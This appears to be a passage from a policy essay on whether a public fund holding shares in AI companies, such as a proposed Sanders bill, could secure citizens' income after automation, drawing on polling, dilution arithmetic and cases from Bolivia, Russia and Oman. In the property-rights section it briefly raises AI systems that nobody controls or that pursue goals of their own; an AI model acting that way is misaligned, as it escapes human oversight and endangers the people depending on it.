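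They are less happy with the Trump administration's approach, which has been to announce deals for shares in more than two dozen companies with almost no public debate. The best-known deal gave the government about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, a stake they value at five times what the government paid. That is a good return, but chip stocks in general rose over the same period, and we can't tell from the gain whether the government made Intel behave any better.

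Wilkins and Tucker's argument depends on the government using its votes for the public. It therefore supports the Sanders bill, with its published voting record and stated goals, much better than a 5% gift with no agreed rules.

### Public support and the new Congress

The idea is popular, at least in outline. The polling company Verasight questioned 1,690 American adults for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) on June 18 and 19, just as Sanders introduced the bill, and named no outside sponsor. Half of them read that an unnamed senator had proposed a law making AI companies hand over half of their shares to a publicly owned fund, and 69% of this group were in favor. The other half read the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64% were in favor.

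The five-point difference could be due to chance, since each half of the sample had only about 850 people. The difference was larger among Republicans, whose support was 59% without Sanders's name and 48% with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

These numbers probably overstate how firm the support is. The survey had no "not sure" option for this question and did not mention the effect on investors, the government's seats on company boards or the size of the payment. Only 21% of those who read the version without a name were strongly in favor. In the same survey, 81% wanted the government to be able to block the release of a risky AI system, so many people evidently want the government to be both an owner and a strict regulator.

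Journalists gave the bill little chance while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take over in January 2027, which improves the odds somewhat. But bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so Sanders would have to introduce this one again, and Trump could veto it. Axios reported that the administration's smaller plan for a deal with the AI companies would likely require a new act of Congress too, although the government got its Intel shares under an existing law on chip subsidies.

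## Whether citizens without bargaining power could keep their stake

A public fund can replace income that people lose, but it does not make anyone need them. Suppose AI does nearly all the work and Americans jointly own half of the industry. The companies would earn just as much if these owners were uneducated or ill. The owners would have a legal claim to their share, but they would depend on others to enforce it. If the government stopped paying them, they would have no work to withhold and perhaps no way to rebel.

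The fund could add to the problem, because a state that gets most of its revenue from AI dividends is a rentier state. Sanders's fund would start well short of that, with a maximum payout of $350 billion, or about 7% of the federal government's annual revenue. But Sanders expects the fund to grow, and revenue from taxes on wages would shrink as AI took over people's jobs.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues develop this objection in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Like Drago and Laine, they think governments treat citizens well largely because they need citizens' work. If AI takes over that work and the state shares out the proceeds, citizens will depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues write that "the state would now have gained economic leverage over humans". The objection applies equally to a basic income paid from taxes, so it is no reason to prefer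 a basic income to a fund.

They also describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich through shares or a basic income but have less and less influence over what the economy does. A fund could pay out reliably for decades and still leave people in that position. *By Default, Capital Will Matter More Than Ever After AGI*, a forerunner of Drago and Laine's essay, also treats inequality as a lesser problem than the lost incentives, but a fund is much better at fixing inequality than at restoring those incentives.

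*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats this as a useful way of looking at two more familiar risks, a small group seizing power and AI systems pursuing goals of their own, rather than as a separate danger. The distinction may not matter much to someone who depends on a fund, since either risk could end the payments.

### Would property rights survive?

The debate over property grew in December 2025 with Trammell and Patel's essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They argue that unless governments tax capital heavily, almost everything will eventually belong to whoever was richest when AI replaced labor, or to their heirs. Many critics objected that this argument takes property rights for granted. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared relying on property rights to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

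Yudkowsky's objection concerns AI that nobody controls, which would defeat any policy in this area. Zvi argues that even if people stay in control of AI, voters who no longer matter to the economy or the army are unlikely to remain the main source of power, so any support they get becomes charity. He adds that a very small tax on such a rich economy could keep everyone in great comfort.

Guive Assadi, who wants AI systems to have property rights too, is more optimistic. The interviewer in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) summarizes his argument as treating property rights as a stable way for people to coordinate. Assadi points out in *The case for AI property rights* that the Nordic social democratic parties began as Marxist parties that wanted to abolish private property. They dropped the idea before they won power, and property in those countries is now extremely secure.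 If Assadi is right, rich owners may defend small owners' shares because a government that seizes those shares could seize the rich owners' shares next.

Zvi replies that governments have often taken the property of wealthy but otherwise powerless groups while respecting everyone else's. This seems a serious problem for a public fund, which is easy to tell apart from private shareholders, so a law could abolish it without threatening anyone else's shares.

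One commenter on the LessWrong post *on owning galaxies* expects property to survive mostly through inertia. The commenter argues that if AI systems keep obeying the law and their makers, the people in charge will be rich and attached to the existing order, and nobody will have time to replace it. Another replies that new elites often overthrow old ones during technological transitions. Neither has much evidence about a transition of this kind. Even secure property rights would not be enough to protect citizens' payments. Alaska halved its dividend in 2016 without taking anything residents legally owned.

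### Losing ground through new shares

A fund's stake can also shrink through ordinary business, when a company issues new shares. Suppose the fund holds 100 of a company's 200 shares, each worth $1, and the company issues 50 new ones to other investors. The fund's stake falls from 50% to 40%, so it can no longer block a majority vote on its own. If the investors pay $1 a share, the fund's holding is still worth $100. If they pay $0.20, the company is worth $210, so each of its 250 shares is worth $0.84 and the fund's holding falls to $84.

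Sanders's U.S. Senate bill would prevent this. Whenever a company issues more shares, including shares for its own staff, it must give the Treasury an equal number. In the example, the fund would get 50 more shares and hold 150 of 300.

This protection costs the other owners money. Suppose the same $200 company wants to raise $50, and the new investors insist on shares worth $50. The company is then worth $250. The fund's half is worth $125 and the new investors hold $50, so the original private shareholders' stake falls from $100 to $75. They would break even only if the $50 investment added $100 to the company's value. Companies would probably borrow instead when they could, since the bill taxes only new shares.

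Keeping half of today's companies also does not help much if growth happens in other companies. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares people who live off AI to the landed aristocracy. Aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, yet they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, in many countries peacefully. Most of the growth went to factories, railways and other new businesses they did not own.

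Beren argues that even small losses to newcomers eventually erode the original owners' share of the economy. If 1% of the economy's value passes to newcomers in each round of growth, that share falls to half after about 69 rounds. Beren thinks established owners usually keep less than half of the new value, which would make the decline far quicker. They may still become much richer in absolute terms, so this kind of dilution threatens citizens' influence more than their dividend.

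A fund that bought shares on the stock market would be especially exposed because it would miss private companies. Trammell and Patel note that these companies, which are mostly closed to small investors, hold 19% of U.S. corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. The Sanders bill does better because it covers private companies and would reach new AI companies as they grew. But it covers businesses that supply AI, so a drug company that merely used AI to replace its staff would probably fall outside it.

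### When the fund sells

The fund could give up its stake voluntarily. If it sold 5% of its shares every year to pay citizens, a 50% stake would fall to about 30% in ten years.

Nothing in Sanders's bill stops the commission from choosing to sell the fund's shares, although Roll Call reported that the fund could not sell them. The bill says only that no payout may require a sale. It also directs any "income or gain" from the shares into the fund, which suggests that its drafters had sales in mind. The rule on new shares would not replace any that the fund sold. If dividends were too small to cover the payouts, Congress might well press the commission to sell.

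### Bolivia takes the shares back

Bolivia once had something close to a citizens' stake. In the mid-1990s, President Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada's government gave private investors half of the largest state companies in return for new investment. Most of the remaining shares went into a collective fund for Bolivians who were adults at the end of 1995. Private pension managers ran the fund, and its dividends were supposed to pay for the Bonosol, a yearly payment of about $248 to people aged 65 and over.

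The fund still had all its shares, but the dividends did not cover the cost of the Bonosol. The next government suspended it after a year and replaced it with a payment of about $60. Sánchez de Lozada restored the Bonosol when he returned to office.

In May 2006, President Evo Morales nationalized Bolivia's gas industry. His decree transferred the citizens' shares in three energy companies to the state oil company without compensation. The Brazilian oil company Petrobras, which had its government's backing, received $112 million for two refineries the following year. This supports Zvi's point that a state can take one group's property without treating all owners alike.

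But elderly Bolivians kept their income. The government promised in the decree to replace the missing dividends, and in 2008 it introduced a larger payment, funded mostly by a tax on gas. People without another pension received 2,400 bolivianos a year, just over $300, starting at age 60 instead of 65.

So the shares were neither necessary nor sufficient for the payment. Political pressure probably mattered more. Protests, largely over gas, had driven out one president in 2003 and another in 2005, and Morales owed his election to many of the same people. Bolivia's example should therefore reassure only citizens who can still threaten a government.

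### Shares that people cannot sell

If citizens owned their shares directly, there would be no single fund for a government to empty, but poor owners may sell too cheaply. In 1992, Russia began giving its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies or sell. Prices were rising extremely fast and many families needed cash, so many people sold their vouchers for very little. Others put them into investment funds that collapsed. Company managers and a small group of businessmen ended up owning much of the most valuable industry.

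Universal basic capital could avoid this by restricting sales. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) favor either basic capital or a basic income financed by taxes on capital. Work spreads income fairly widely because each person has only one brain to work with, while a few people can own most of the computers and robots. If AI can do every essential task, they expect nearly all income to go to the owners of that equipment. To spread income widely, a policy would then have to change who owns the equipment or who receives the income from it.

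A ban on selling keeps citizens from selling their stakes, as Russians did, but it does not keep a government from taking them. Bolivians could not sell their shares in the collective fund, and the government took them anyway. A ban also prevents people who see trouble coming from selling and moving their money somewhere safer.

### Why some rulers share

Oil states offer some evidence about what makes a government share income it can earn without its people's work. Drago and Laine compare two autocracies, Oman and the less generous Equatorial Guinea. The United Nations estimated that about 11 of every 1,000 children in Oman died before age five in 2019, compared with about 80 in Equatorial Guinea.

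The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to its rulers' fear of revolution. In the 1960s and 1970s, left-wing rebels in the province of Dhofar tried to overthrow the monarchy. Sultan Qaboos, who took power in 1970, spent oil money on schools and clinics to win people over. Equatorial Guinea's rulers faced coup plots but no comparable mass movement. Eibl and Hertog compared many countries and found a similar effect in oil-rich states where rebels wanted to take over the central government.

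Omanis gained a welfare state without much labor leverage, which is more encouraging than the intelligence curse would suggest. Unfortunately, they gained it through a threat that Drago and Laine expect AI to remove. David Duvenaud, who cowrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in an interview with Wiblin that democracy spread because countries that educated and empowered their citizens had stronger economies and armies. AI that could both work and fight would also weaken the pressure to empower citizens.

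Oman kept its welfare state long after it defeated the rebels, so a government may go on sharing wealth out of habit. But the sultan never quite stopped fearing revolt. When Omanis protested in 2011, he promised 50,000 new jobs.

### Acting early, voting shares and the example of pensioners

Huang and Manning propose sharing the wealth before advanced AI arrives. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, likewise want governments to tax AI use while they still have an incentive to. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, finds some support for acting early. The later a redistributive tax starts in the simulation, the more inequality remains at the end, and each further delay does more damage than the last.

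Acting early makes it much easier for citizens to get a stake, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep it. Alaska's governor halved the dividend even though Alaskans still had jobs and votes. Early on, people can demand stronger protection, such as a constitutional payout rule, and get used to receiving the money. That would make a cut harder and more noticeable, but it would not help against a government that could safely ignore both the constitution and the protests.

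Attaching votes to the shares would give citizens some power as well as income. A public owner with half the votes could, for example, stop a company from selling the government tools for suppressing protest. But under the Sanders bill, politicians choose the commission that casts those votes, so the government would partly be policing itself. Individual accounts could let citizens vote directly, but Beren doubts that shareholders control companies very well even now. Managers know far more about the business, and investors with small stakes in many companies have little reason to study any of them. Companies run by AI would be even harder to supervise.

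Pensioners seem to be a counterexample, because they keep their houses, shares and state pensions without working. Drago answered that they earned this protection while they had leverage. Another reason to doubt the comparison is that workers have their own reasons to defend pensions, since they expect to grow old and have elderly parents. If nobody works, pensioners lose these allies. Still, pensioners show that people can hold property for decades after they stop producing anything, as long as someone powerful wants the same rules to last.

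### Paying citizens now or building a fund

Paying citizens early could be safer if they may be unable to defend a fund later. Wossnig's simulation of 2,000 households gives a rough idea of the trade-off. In it, foreign companies own the AI a country uses and take about 13% of national output in license fees. In one version, the government taxes the fees and pays the money straight to citizens. In another, it puts a levy on AI revenue and saves the money.

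| Result in the mature economy | No AI tax | 30% tax on fees, paid to citizens | 10% levy on AI revenue, saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue, share of output | 0% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Wealth inequality (Gini, where 0 is complete equality) | 0.544 | 0.506 | 0.535 |
| Government's net worth, relative to output | 0.9 times | 0.9 times | 2.8 times |
| Share of the country's capital owned by foreigners | 69% | 40% | 51% |

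Paying the money to citizens reduced inequality more than saving it did, but left the government no richer, while saving it tripled the government's net worth. The two versions use different taxes, so the gap reflects both the taxes and how the government used the money. Foreigners ended up with less of the country's capital when citizens got the money than when the government saved it, although Wossnig argues that saving the proceeds brings ownership back to the country.

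The results apply better to Britain than to the United States, where most of the large AI companies are based. Wossnig also tested a citizens' fund alongside a basic income and a 15% income tax, and the government in that test fell ever deeper into debt. A fund evidently cannot close the gap when promised payments cost far more than the state collects.

Wossnig leaves the choice between households and the state to politics. Money that people have already received is harder for a later government to take, but they may spend it before they lose their jobs. A fund keeps more for later, but the government could take it. The simulation cannot show which is safer, because the simulated government always pays what the rules require.
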